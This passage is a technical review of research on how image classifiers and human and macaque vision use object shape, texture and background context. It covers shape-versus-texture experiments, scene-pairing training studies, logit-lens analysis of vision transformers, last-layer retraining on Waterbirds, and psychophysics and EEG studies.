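The best-known evidence comes from a 2018 experiment by Robert Geirhos and others, who combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People shown a cat with an elephant's skin mostly answered "cat", while standard convolutional networks answered "elephant". Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the design exaggerated the difference. The elephant's skin covered the background as well as the cat, so the texture filled a larger area than the shape. The added texture also contained colours and small pieces of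 outline. People chose their answers by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. The background texture is especially relevant here, because a network that used the whole picture would have appeared to prefer texture.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of putting two in conflict. They smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, then used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt small parts as well. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after smoothing and 83% after the 3-by-3 shuffle, but only 28% after the 6-by-6 shuffle. People kept 76% after the 6-by-6 shuffle. The researchers conclude that the network relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear.

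Newer models did better on the fine shuffle. A ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, kept 65%. Models trained on pictures paired with text came closest to people overall, but several other designs, including EfficientNet, still depended heavily on local shape.

In the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) objects that smoothing doesn't remove all the texture. Measurements by Burgert and colleagues support this, since almost the same smoothing left about half of the texture on their scale. The 80% is therefore the accuracy when texture is weakened rather than removed.

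Kayyam trained small networks on 28-by-28-pixel images in which every square had stripes and every circle had dots, so either shape or texture was enough to give the right answer. Texture appeared only on the object, so the background couldn't influence the result. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks classified by texture and accuracy collapsed. Kayyam attributes this preference to the design of convolutional networks, in which filters cover small areas and pooling layers discard the arrangement of parts by merging neighbouring responses.

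Kayyam's own comparison weakens that conclusion. A vision transformer and a plain network without any convolution also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution can't be the only cause. Stripes and dots may simply be easier to tell apart than squares and circles in such small pictures.

Neither side of this dispute tested whether a bias toward texture makes networks rely on the background. A network that classifies by local shapes could also use the background, because window frames and tree trunks have local shapes.

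### One label for the whole picture

Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems* that giving each picture a single label leads networks to merge an object with its usual place. They compared networks with human brains, then changed how often objects and places appeared together in training.

The comparison used 48 pictures, four each of six animals and of the six scenes where those animals usually live, such as ice for polar bears and jungle for gorillas. The animals appeared on neutral backgrounds, so a polar bear picture contained no ice. The researchers measured how similar the responses to each pair of pictures were, to see whether the responses to an animal were more like those to other animals or those to its own scene.

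In brain scans of 19 people, higher visual areas clearly separated animals from scenes. A weak link between an animal and its usual scene appeared in frontal and parietal areas, which help guide behaviour. That link may partly reflect the task, because participants had to judge how often they would see each picture together with the previous one.

The four networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, had trained on ImageNet. Their early layers responded to simple visual properties and their middle layers separated animals from scenes. In the final layers, the responses to each animal resembled the responses to its usual scene. These responses matched people's judgments of which animals and scenes go together fairly well, although nobody had trained the networks to make such judgments.

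To test whether the training pictures had caused these links, Bracci and colleagues made new collections of pictures by pasting cut-out objects onto unrelated scenes. The objects were buses, clocks, dogs, giraffes, televisions and umbrellas. The scenes were church interiors, deserts, glaciers, underwater views, forests and rubbish dumps. Each collection had 10,500 composites of the same objects and scenes, and only the pairing differed. It ranged from random, where each object appeared in any given kind of scene one time in six, to fixed, where each kind of object always appeared in the same kind of scene. The researchers trained five copies of AlexNet on each collection.

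They then showed the networks objects on neutral backgrounds and scenes without objects. The table shows how closely the networks' responses matched the trained pairings, measured as a transformed correlation in which 0 means no match.

| Objects in their assigned scene during training | Match with the trained pairings |
|---|---|
| 16.7% (random) | 0.01 |
| 58.3% | 0.20 |
| 83.3% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.32 |

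The networks formed no link between objects and scenes when the two were paired at random. A clear link had already appeared when only 58.3% of the training pictures showed an object in its assigned scene. Because these assignments were arbitrary, the link can't have come from a natural resemblance between objects and their surroundings.

Grouping by category weakened as the pairings became more regular. The match with category was 0.17 with random pairing and below 0.06 in the other three conditions. These figures may exaggerate the change, because the patterns that the researchers used to measure category and pairing overlapped considerably, so a stronger match with one could reduce the separate contribution of the other.

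Networks trained with fixed pairings scored 85% on validation pictures and the rest scored below 72%, so using the scene evidently helped. Bracci and colleagues show that pairings in the training pictures change a network's internal responses, but they don't report accuracy with swapped backgrounds.

It also leaves the role of the single label untested, because every network in the experiment learned from one label per picture. A direct test would train matching networks with and without outlines of the objects. Object detectors, which learn from boxes drawn around objects, lost less accuracy than whole-image classifiers at new camera sites, but the detector that mistook a cat for a zebra was still using the surroundings. So marking the object may reduce the problem without removing it.

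### Data, objective or architecture?

The experiment with arbitrary pairings is the clearest evidence that the data matter. The link between objects and scenes disappeared when the pairing was random, even though the design and the objective stayed the same. Training methods matter too. Burgert and colleagues kept the basic design of a ResNet-50 but more than doubled the accuracy it retained after the fine shuffle.

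But learners trained on the same figures don't all learn the same rule. Malhotra and colleagues compared people and the ResNet-50 with a statistical calculation that had no initial bias and used all the information in the training figures. The calculation learned both cues, while the network favoured the planted one and most people used shape. People also had a lifetime of experience seeing objects, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the brain's design from that of experience.

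Kayyam argues that changing the data alters a network's behaviour but leaves the underlying bias in place, so the bias returns when the data change again. The shape-trained network's switch to the planted cue is consistent with this, but also with the opposite view, that a network simply uses whichever cues help with its latest training pictures.

The objective is harder to separate from the other two. Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which a modified penalty forced networks to use all the available information, instead of stopping at the first good predictor. In Nagarajan and colleagues' theory, the imbalance is in the data, but it causes errors because gradient descent moves toward small weights and makes smaller and smaller corrections. The linear classifiers they studied didn't use the background when the data had neither kind of imbalance.

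The pixel experiments test the role of architecture most directly. Malhotra and colleagues replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with fixed filters modelled on the edge-detecting cells of V1, and kept the pixel in the training pictures. With suitable filter settings, the network scored about the same whether the pixel was right, wrong or missing. Changing the architecture was therefore enough to block this cue, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from about 95% to about 70%, partly because the modified network also discarded colour. The filters blocked the pixel because it was so small. The researchers expect that a network would still learn any predictive cue large enough to pass through the filters, which probably includes backgrounds such as grass and sand.

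## Where inside a network does the background win over the object?

A network's later layers receive signals from both the animal and the scenery. If the network labels a cow on sand "camel", it may have failed to extract any features specific to cows in any layer. Or it may have extracted them, but the last layers gave more weight to the sand when they combined the evidence.

When a network misclassifies a cow because of the background, it may have extracted the cow and lost it in a later layer, or it may never have extracted the cow at all. Researchers should be able to identify the animal from an earlier layer's activations for the same misclassified picture only in the first case. Testing the network with the cow on plain grey doesn't distinguish the two cases, since a network might extract a cow from an empty background but not from a cluttered one.

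### Do more layers separate the object?

Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, studied whether adding layers helps a network separate an object from its background. They cut out 27 kinds of object, such as guitars, speedboats and table lamps, and placed them on white, congruent and incongruent backgrounds. Thirty-eight people saw the pictures for 32 milliseconds each, followed by a mask of scrambled picture fragments, and then chose from the 27 names. These people made the fewest errors on white backgrounds and the most on incongruent ones.

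The researchers gave the same task to seven ResNets with 6 to 152 layers, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a network's top five out of 1,000. Every network did worst on incongruent backgrounds, but the loss was largest for the networks with 6 and 10 layers and shrank with depth. Unlike people, the networks did at least as well on congruent backgrounds as on white, and the 6-layer network did better. The scores of people and networks aren't directly comparable, because the networks saw larger objects that were always in the centre, while people saw them in any of nine positions.

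Adding random noise to the object alone lowered accuracy modestly on congruent backgrounds and severely on incongruent ones, so the networks could use the background to find the right label when it matched the object. When the background was incongruent, adding noise to it alone improved accuracy.

Seijdel and colleagues also slid a grey square across each picture and recorded how much the score for the correct label changed. Covering the background changed the score less in deeper networks. But on white and congruent backgrounds, covering the object also changed it less, so the background result may be partly because deeper networks are less affected when any part of a picture is missing.

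In another experiment, the researchers trained networks of 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers on photographs of ten kinds of animal, either whole or with the background removed by a segmentation program. All four networks at first learned faster from the photographs without backgrounds. This advantage lasted throughout training for the 6-layer network but soon disappeared for the deeper ones. The deeper networks had apparently learned from whole photographs to largely separate the animal from its background.

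Seijdel and colleagues conclude that a deep enough network segments objects implicitly, without a separate step that assigns pixels to the object or the background. Each layer responds more selectively than the last to features of the objects the network has learned to name, so the background gradually loses influence, with no single point at which segmentation is finished.

That description of the results is reasonable, but "segmentation" may be too strong, since a network that is less influenced by the background might still be unable to outline the object. Deeper ResNets are also more accurate, which can by itself shrink a background gap. Most of these measurements come from the networks' final scores, so they don't show whether the shallow networks never extracted the objects or extracted them and lost them later.

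### Reading a class from every patch

Bersch and colleagues used 75,000 of their composites to look for where the failure occurs inside ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The network normally computes its answer from the classification token, but its final layer can also convert the numbers for any of the 196 patches into a label. This method, called the logit lens, shows which class scores highest for each patch at each stage of processing.

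The researchers compared each patch's label with the class of the pasted object and with the class of the object that they had painted out of the scene. If *D* is the distance between two classes, the "semantic pull" of a patch is

pull = *D*(patch label, background class) − *D*(patch label, object class)

A patch counts for the object if its pull is above 0.0945, for the background if it is below −0.0945, and as undecided otherwise. The threshold is based on how much the pull varies in early layers, where the labels are still uninformative. If 90 patches count for the object and 30 for the background, the object's share of the decided patches is 0.75.

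This share, together with the number of patches that name the object's exact class, defines four outcomes.

| Outcome | Final answer | Patch evidence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Clean win | Right | At least 20 patches name the object, and its share is above 0.75 |
| Contested win | Right | Anything weaker |
| Found but lost | Wrong | At least 20 patches name the object |
| No detection | Wrong | Fewer than 20 patches name the object |

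In the found-but-lost cases, about 54 patches matched the object's label by the end, compared with about 142 in clean wins and 3 or 4 in no-detection cases. The correct label had a median rank of second in the found-but-lost cases and was among the network's top five in 98.7% of them, compared with only 37% of no-detection cases.

Until the second-to-last layer, the classification token and the patches both moved towards the object's class. In the last layer, the patches kept moving towards it, but the token moved away. This reversal is partly due to the researchers selecting only pictures with a wrong final answer, so any token that had the right label earlier must have lost it.

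The patch labels don't show where the object is. A pasted object covered about a tenth of the picture on average, or about 20 patches, so most of the 142 patches in a typical clean win must show scenery. Self-attention has evidently spread information about the object to those scenery patches. The final labels therefore reflect evidence already mixed across patches, and a small object counts as "found" only if information about it has spread beyond its own patches.

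ViT-B/16 named 57.2% of the composites correctly. Another 14.1% were found but lost, and the remaining 28.7%, about two-thirds of all errors, were no-detection cases. As the objects became less related to the backgrounds, the found-but-lost share changed only modestly, and Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that no-detection cases account for most of the drop in accuracy. Weak evidence for the object seems to be a bigger problem in this network than failing to use strong evidence. But the logit lens finds only information in the form that the final layer uses, so the network may still contain information about some objects in the no-detection group.

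### Can the lost objects be recovered?

In found-but-lost cases, the patches classified as the runner-up class, often the correct one, tended to form a tight cluster, while those for the winning class were more scattered. Bersch and colleagues used this difference to decide when to swap the network's first and second choices. They measured a class's spread as the average distance of its patches from their centre. Four patches in a two-by-two block have a spread of 0.71, while four at the corners of the whole grid have a spread of 9.19.

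The rule swaps the two choices only if three conditions hold. In the second-to-last layer, the runner-up's spread must be smaller than the first choice's by more than 1. The final scores of the two classes must differ by less than 1, which means the network was nearly undecided. The distance between the classes must exceed 0.5, which avoids swapping similar labels such as two breeds of dog.

The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost cases and 428 other errors, but made 456 correct answers wrong. The net gain was 4,249 pictures out of 75,000, or 5.7 percentage points. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds on these same pictures. They then applied the rule with the same thresholds to four other transformers.

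| Model | Correct | Found but lost | No detection | Change from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 57.2% | 14.1% | 28.7% | +5.7 points |
| ViT-S/16 | 46.3% | 5.7% | 48.0% | +0.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 58.7% | 8.2% | 33.1% | +1.1 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 52.5% | 8.3% | 39.2% | +1.9 |
| ViT-RelPos-B/16 | 51.9% | 14.9% | 33.2% | +1.9 |

The gains of 1 to 2 points better indicate what the rule could do elsewhere. In the smallest network, ViT-S/16, the rule recovered some found-but-lost cases but spoiled a larger number of correct answers, so it produced a net gain only because it happened to fix other errors. ViT-RelPos-B/16 has no classification token and averages its patches instead, yet about as many of its answers were found but lost as in ViT-B/16, so the token can't be the whole explanation. Bersch and colleagues present the rule as a diagnostic test and say it doesn't establish what causes these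 errors.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another way to recover information about the object is to replace the network's last layer with a new one, trained on pictures in which the background no longer predicts the label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), using Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. Only 240 of the dataset's 4,795 training pictures have a mismatched background.

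A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%. The researchers then replaced the last layer and trained only the new one, using a small set with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the network benefited less from the usual pairings.

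The last layer only multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds them up, so it can't supply information about a bird that the earlier layers failed to extract. Those layers must therefore have extracted the information needed to recognize most of the birds the network originally got wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a composite was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a bird contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and the land behind it contributes −3, the total is −1 and the network classifies the image as "landbird", even though it recognized the bird correctly. Vision-language models also combine objects and backgrounds nearly additively, which a later section covers.

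The result was similar with an even more lopsided training set, in which every bird had a matching background. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test composites but 94% with the birds on plain grey. However, this ResNet-50 had already been trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise birds before it saw any of these composites.

Later work suggests that pretraining on ImageNet matters a lot. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) cites a result of about 88% worst-group accuracy from a network trained only on ImageNet, except for a new last layer trained on the birds. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) trains a smaller network, ResNet-18, from random weights. Retraining its last layer gave 73.3% accuracy on the mismatched pictures, compared with 67.4% for ordinary training. The networks and measures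 differ, but much of the bird information that Kirichenko and colleagues recovered probably came from ImageNet.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without this head start, on pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1 as a planted cue, and the bottom half showed the object to classify. When the digit always matched the label, the networks got 0% right in the worst group. A new last layer could still classify the bottom half accurately if it showed clothing or other digits, but not if it showed cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart. When the cue was right only 99% of the time, the new layer could classify the cars and trucks too. A network may therefore fail to extract an object when an easy cue always matches the label, but a few exceptions in training can be enough to prevent this.

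### What the last layer can't separate

Retraining the last layer can stop a network from relying on numbers that describe only the background, but it works less well when the numbers mix object and background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced the gain on Waterbirds, raising accuracy on waterbirds over land from 72.9% to 92.6%. They then examined a network that classified skin lesions as harmless or cancerous. Nearly half of the harmless cases in its training set, but none of the cancerous ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin.

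Some of this network's units responded mainly to lesions, and others to patches. A third, mixed kind responded to the patch if there was one and to the lesion otherwise. The new last layer dropped many of the patch units but kept some of the mixed ones. This evidence comes from heat maps of a few examples, and Le and colleagues caution that such maps may not be accurate.

Chew and Wang trace much of the mixing to the averaging step near the end of a convolutional network. Take a filter whose output is a grid of 49 squares. A bird covers 9 of them and produces a response of 5 in each. If the water behind it produces a response of 1 in the other 40, the average is

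(9 × 5 + 40 × 1) / 49 = 1.73

When the same bird is on land that produces no response, the average is 0.92. The bird and background signals are in different squares before averaging, but the last layer receives only the average, so it can't separate the bird's contribution from the background's.

Chew and Wang measured the mixing using pictures with a digit in one half and an object in the other. They replaced each half in turn with one from another picture and recorded how much the network's output changed. The object's share of the total change was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% with a new last layer. When they also replaced the averaging with an attention module, which learns how much weight to give each position, the share rose to 95.2%. The share was 95.6% for a network trained without any useful cue.

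The attention module also beat last-layer retraining alone on all six collections tested, by 1.2 to 4.0 points, though by only 1.3 on Waterbirds. It gave no clear advantage when the cue was the object's colour, since selecting positions in an image cannot separate an object from its colour. Bersch and colleagues did not determine whether convolutional networks also detect objects and then lose that information. These results suggest that they can, at least when the object and the cue are in different places.

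A network could also discard information about the object before the last layer. To check, Hameed and colleagues trained a new classifier on activations selected from every layer of a ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 92.8% using the last layer's inputs alone, so there was no sign that later layers had lost useful information about the birds. Using every layer did help by 2.6 points on hair colour in photographs of faces.

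The Waterbirds results therefore suggest mainly a failure to combine the evidence, while the ImageNet-OOC1k results more often suggest that evidence is missing. But the tasks are very different. Waterbirds has two labels, and the new last layer is trained to detect exactly those two kinds of bird. Bersch and colleagues kept the original 1,000-label last layer instead of training a new one on their composites. A new layer might detect objects in some of their no-detection cases, so it isn't yet clear how often evidence for the object is truly missing.

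### Feedback when the scene is cluttered

Brains can process the same picture again through feedback connections, which standard classifiers lack. Using one feedback loop three times is much like passing the picture through three extra layers with identical weights. Seijdel and colleagues therefore suggest that extra layers in a network may serve some of the same functions as feedback in the brain. In their tests, incongruent backgrounds affected CORnet-S, which has feedback loops, much less than CORnet-Z, which has none. CORnet-Z is also shallower, so the loops may not explain the difference.

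The mask in their experiment with people probably limited this kind of feedback. They report that the background affects people less when the same pictures appear without a mask, but they don't give figures.

In recordings from the human brain, *Scene complexity modulates degree of feedback activity during object detection* (2018) also found that feedback activity depended on how complex the scene was when people looked for animals in photographs. It remains unknown which part of the brain detects scene complexity. The study proposes the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds strongly to scenes, because scene complexity affected activity there more than in regions selective for objects or faces.

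Speed alone can't show whether the brain has used feedback. *Beyond core object recognition* (2019) reports that after 79 milliseconds, brain activity began to reveal which unobstructed object a person was viewing, and that it did so most clearly at 140 milliseconds. These times fit a mostly forward process. But feedback can reach the area immediately below in as little as 10 milliseconds, according to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (2014), so even a fast response may include some feedback.

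Brains may also segment some pictures before recognising what is in them, whereas Seijdel and colleagues describe a gradual process in networks. *Segmentation precedes face categorization under suboptimal conditions* (2015) found that segmentation came first when the pictures lacked the simple visual cues that allow fast categorisation.

The brain seems to use feedback to bring scene context into object recognition, as well as to separate objects from their surroundings. *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition* (2021) tested which brain areas people needed at different moments. To recognise isolated objects, they needed early visual cortex at 60–100 milliseconds and again, presumably because of feedback, at 160–200 milliseconds, even though there was no clutter to remove. When people had to rely on the scene to recognise an object, feedback to object-selective cortex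 was important instead.

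## Do people and monkeys rely on the background too?

If people use the scene to recognise objects, an unusual scene should sometimes mislead them. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s by showing people pictures for a fraction of a second. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, showed 96 students line drawings of places such as kitchens and streets. Each student read the name of an object, saw a drawing for 150 milliseconds (too short for a second eye movement), and then saw a mask of random lines with a dot marking one spot. The student then said whether the named object had been there.

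Some of the objects broke one or more of five rules about how things fit into a scene. A fire hydrant could float in the air, be transparent enough to show the building behind it, stand in a kitchen, sit on top of a mailbox or be larger than a building. Students missed 45.0% of the objects that broke a rule, compared with 24.9% of those that broke none.

We can't safely attribute that 20-point difference to unlikely backgrounds alone, because it averages over all the kinds of violation. In only 14 of the 205 altered drawings was the object's sole problem that it didn't belong in the scene. A hydrant in a kitchen was no harder to detect than a hydrant on a mailbox in a street, so being in the wrong position can matter as much as having the wrong background. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) applies the same distinctions to computer vision, with a coffee mug that rests on a table, floats in the air or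 stands on a chair.

An out-of-place object did not make other objects in the scene harder for the students to detect. They spotted a normal hydrant just as well when a sofa was floating in the same street. But adding an elephant to a living room could make the object detector that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested stop detecting a cup elsewhere in the room.

### Seeing the object or guessing it

A student who sees a kitchen may simply be readier to say "yes" to a frying pan than to a hydrant. To allow for this kind of bias, Biederman and colleagues used a measure called *d*′, which combines hits (saying "yes" when the object is there) with false alarms (saying "yes" when it isn't):

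*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who says "yes" to everything has equal hit and false-alarm rates, which gives a *d*′ of 0. In the experiment, *d*′ fell from 1.62 for objects that broke no rules to 1.14, 0.78 and 0.54 for objects that broke one, two and three rules.

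Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson argued in 1998 that this calculation had not removed the bias. Davenport (2005), in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*, explains the problem. People gave more false alarms for objects that suited the scene than for objects that didn't, but the original analysis averaged the two rates. Suppose people perceive likely and unlikely objects about equally well, and only their readiness to say "yes" differs:

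| | Likely object | Unlikely object |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80% | 60% |
| False alarms | 30% | 14% |
| *d*′ with each object's own false-alarm rate | 1.37 | 1.33 |
| *d*′ with the average rate of 22% | 1.61 | 1.03 |

Averaging creates a large difference where there is almost none. Hollingworth and Henderson ran their own version and found an effect of the scene when they used the averaged rate, but not when they used separate rates. They also found no effect when people chose between two objects that either both suited the scene or both didn't. They concluded that the brain identifies objects separately from their surroundings. Davenport argues that their tests favoured the unlikely objects, because any unlikely object in a picture was always the one being tested, and people saw the same objects and scenes many times.

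Davenport and Mary Potter avoided both problems in experiments published in 2004. They pasted a large object into each of 28 colour photographs, showed each picture once for 80 milliseconds, covered it with a mask and asked people to type what they had seen. People were more accurate at naming either the object or the setting when the two suited each other.

People did best when the object had no background, so even a fitting scene hurts their performance, presumably because they have to find the object in it. Seijdel and colleagues found the same for people but not for networks, which suggests that helpful backgrounds aided the networks more, or that clutter hindered them less.

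Typing an answer doesn't rule out guessing either. Someone who glimpses a farm and a pink shape may well type "pig". But the dispute matters less for comparing people with classifiers than for a theory of perception. A classifier's answer is also a best guess from everything in the picture. The practical comparison depends on whether the answer changes with the background, as it sometimes does when people get only a glimpse.

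### The same pictures for people and networks

In *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation make object recognition harder*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016) had people and two convolutional networks classify pictures as cars, ships, motorcycles or animals. They made the pictures from three-dimensional computer models and varied each object's size, position and rotation across four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, size and position changed by up to 60% and rotation by up to 90 degrees. The background was either plain grey or a photograph chosen at random from a pool of 3,907. People saw each picture for 25 milliseconds, then a blank screen for 25 milliseconds, then a mask of noise.

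On plain grey, people got more than 90% right even in the hardest step. On photographs, they coped well with small changes to the object, but their accuracy fell substantially as the changes grew, so backgrounds hurt most when the object was hard to recognise. In the hardest step, accuracy on photographs was about 20 points higher if the objects never turned in depth. Because the researchers chose the photographs at random, the backgrounds probably lowered accuracy more by adding clutter than by creating false expectations. Neither luminance nor contrast explained people's accuracy.

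The networks, AlexNet and a 19-layer version of VGG, beat people on the photographic backgrounds. They scored about 100% when the objects varied in only one way. Whatever made the task harder for people generally made it harder for the networks too.

The networks' victory should be discounted somewhat, because they had more training for the task than people did. For each condition, Kheradpisheh and colleagues trained a new final classifier on 1,200 pictures from the same set it would be tested on, while people had only a few practice trials. Since the backgrounds were random, the classifier could learn that scenery didn't help with this task, much as the retrained last layers did on Waterbirds. The researchers also didn't test the networks on plain grey backgrounds, because they expected the task to be too easy, so we can't tell how much a background hurts a network's performance compared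 with a person's.

### What people expect from an empty scene

To measure what people infer from scenery alone, Katti, Peelen and Arun (2019), in *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations*, showed people scenes without cars or pedestrians and asked how likely a car or a person was to appear there later, where it would be and how large. Different people gave very similar answers. When the researchers split the participants into two groups, the groups' average likelihood ratings correlated at 0.94 for cars and 0.87 for people. Signs and cables raised the ratings for cars, and benches and stairs raised them for people.

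The researchers then tested whether these expectations could improve two networks of the time. They trained a program to predict the human ratings from the coarse layout of a scene, so people didn't have to rate every new photograph. A simple classifier combined the program's predictions with each network's confidence.

| Network | Looking for | Network alone | With predicted human expectations |
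|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Cars | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | People | 80.6% | 82.0% |
| AlexNet | Cars | 83.5% | 87.1% |
| AlexNet | People | 73.4% | 77.1% |

Gains of 1.4 to 3.8 points mean that these networks were using context too little or in the wrong way on ordinary photographs. Katti and colleagues conclude that people and networks represent context in qualitatively different ways. They suggest that the difference comes from experience, since people often see streets without cars, while networks train mostly on pictures that contain the object.

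That conclusion seems too strong. In the same study, internal features from networks trained to recognise objects or scenes predicted the human likelihood ratings slightly better than the researchers' best model. So networks can contain much of the information behind people's expectations, even if their confidence in "car" doesn't fully reflect it.

The correction also works partly by making the network favor objects that usually appear in a scene, so it accepts a weak match where the object is likely and rejects a strong one where it is unlikely. This removed some false alarms, such as box-like shapes that the network had labeled as cars. But it could also reject a real car in an unusual place, the same kind of error as failing to recognize a cow on a beach. Katti and colleagues tested the method on ordinary scenes, where such cases are rare.

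### What brain recordings can show

*Human visual cortex and deep convolutional neural network care deeply about object background* (Loke, Seijdel and colleagues, 2023) compared four convolutional networks with the brain activity of 62 people, recorded through electrodes on the scalp (EEG). The participants saw each picture for 34 milliseconds. Each picture showed a bird, cat, frisbee, fire hydrant or suitcase, on plain grey or on one of three increasingly complex artificial backgrounds.

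To compare the brain with the networks, the researchers measured how much the brain's responses differed between every pair of pictures, and did the same for each layer of each network. They then checked whether these differences depended on the presence of a background, its complexity or the object's category.

In the brain recordings, a signal that distinguished objects on plain grey from objects on a background appeared after about 87 milliseconds. A signal for the background's complexity followed at 91 milliseconds, and a much weaker one for the object's category at 110. Similarly, the networks' early layers mostly reflected the background, and category emerged in later layers. In AlexNet, the shallowest of the four networks, responses still grouped by background at the output.

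Any system that responds to local contrast should produce a large background signal, because a busy picture differs from a grey one almost everywhere, while a cat and a suitcase on the same background differ only in the area they cover. Networks with random, untrained weights also produced one, and in them the signal persisted into the last layers instead of fading. Loke and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that brains and networks both separate object from background, but the untrained networks suggest that at least part of the signal is a response to how much there is in the picture.

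The recordings also reveal little about what people would answer. A strong background signal at 87 milliseconds could come from a person who named every object correctly on every background, or from one whom the background often misled. For the same reason, a network can match brain activity well without recognising objects as people do. The better a network layer separated plain pictures from busy ones, the better it tended to match the EEG, with correlations from 0.62 for ResNet-50 to 0.99 for AlexNet. Layers that better separated the categories did not match the EEG better, and in VGG-16 they matched it clearly worse. Loke and colleagues also caution that their artificial backgrounds carried no information about the object. Real scenery usually carries some.

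Studies that use meaningful scenes address the question more directly. The review *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* describes objects so degraded that people can't identify them alone but easily recognise them in their usual setting. When people saw a degraded object in its scene, activity in their visual cortex closely resembled the activity for a clear picture of the object alone. Adding together separate responses to the degraded object and the scene could not explain the resemblance. The bird classifier that Kirichenko and colleagues examined did combine bird and background almost by addition, but the measurements of brains and of the classifier are too different to prove that brains work in another way.

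The brain seems to do extra work on objects that don't suit their scene. *Semantic object processing is modulated by prior scene context* reports an EEG experiment in which a model based on the objects' meanings matched brain activity more closely when the object clashed with the scene than when it fitted. The difference also appeared more than 600 milliseconds into the response. A standard classifier runs the same sequence of layers for every picture, surprising or not.

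Networks learn some of the same associations between objects as people do. Aminoff, Baror and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual associations represented both in neural networks and human behavior*, showed VGG-16 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, including 73 pairs that belong together, such as an easel and a palette. In the last layers, the network's responses to paired objects were more alike than its responses to unrelated ones, although the paired objects looked no more alike than the unrelated ones. Bracci and colleagues found much the same for animals and their usual scenes.

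Across all pairs, the network's similarities had a correlation of about 0.8 with people's judgments of whether two objects were related. This mostly shows that both can distinguish related pairs from unrelated ones. Among the related pairs alone, the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.23 in three experiments, and it was statistically significant in just one.

### Macaques and people in front of noise

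Rhesus macaques have a visual system much like ours and can learn the same tasks. Collet, Fize and VanRullen (2015), in *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization*, tested how two macaques and fifteen people told animals from objects such as tools and vehicles. Each picture appeared for 50 milliseconds. If it contained an animal, the viewer had to lift a hand from a pad within 800 milliseconds. The monkeys got a drop of juice for each correct answer.

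The researchers showed the cut-outs in grey on photographs of natural or man-made scenes and matched the pictures for contrast and luminance. Animals counted as congruent with natural scenes, and objects with man-made ones. To keep the task difficult, a program made the cut-outs partly transparent whenever a viewer was doing too well.

Other trials replaced the scene with visual noise. Any picture can be broken down into overlapping patterns of stripes, each with a width, orientation, strength and position. Collet and colleagues averaged the strengths over 100 photographs and then shifted the stripes at random. The resulting noise has no recognisable objects or layout, but it keeps the photographs' typical balance of coarse and fine detail, and of vertical, horizontal and slanted lines. This balance depends on the type of scene; man-made scenes, for instance, are full of straight edges. The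 researchers varied how "natural" the noise was, in steps of 10%, by changing how many of the 100 photographs showed nature.

In the table, accuracy is the average of the share of animals the viewer responded to and the share of objects the viewer correctly ignored. The last two columns give *d*′ on congruent backgrounds minus *d*′ on incongruent ones.

| Viewer | Accuracy, congruent scene | Accuracy, incongruent scene | Effect on *d*′, real scenes | Effect on *d*′, noise |
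|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey Dy | 76.6% | 65.9% | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Monkey Rx | 83.9% | 80.1% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| People | 79.7% | 76.1% | 0.26 | −0.15 |

With real scenes, an incongruent background lowered accuracy by about 11 points for one monkey and about 4 points for the other monkey and for people. With noise, the monkeys showed the same pattern, detecting animals better the more "natural" the noise was. People showed no such benefit. Their small negative figure isn't significant by itself, but across all eleven steps they did slightly better as the noise became less congruent.

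Collet and colleagues suggest that people saw the noise just as texture. A curved animal would then stand out more against straight lines than against curves, the reverse of what we would expect from context. The monkeys seem to have relied on the statistics of the background whether or not it showed a place. The effect appeared about 60 milliseconds earlier in their responses to noise than to scenes.

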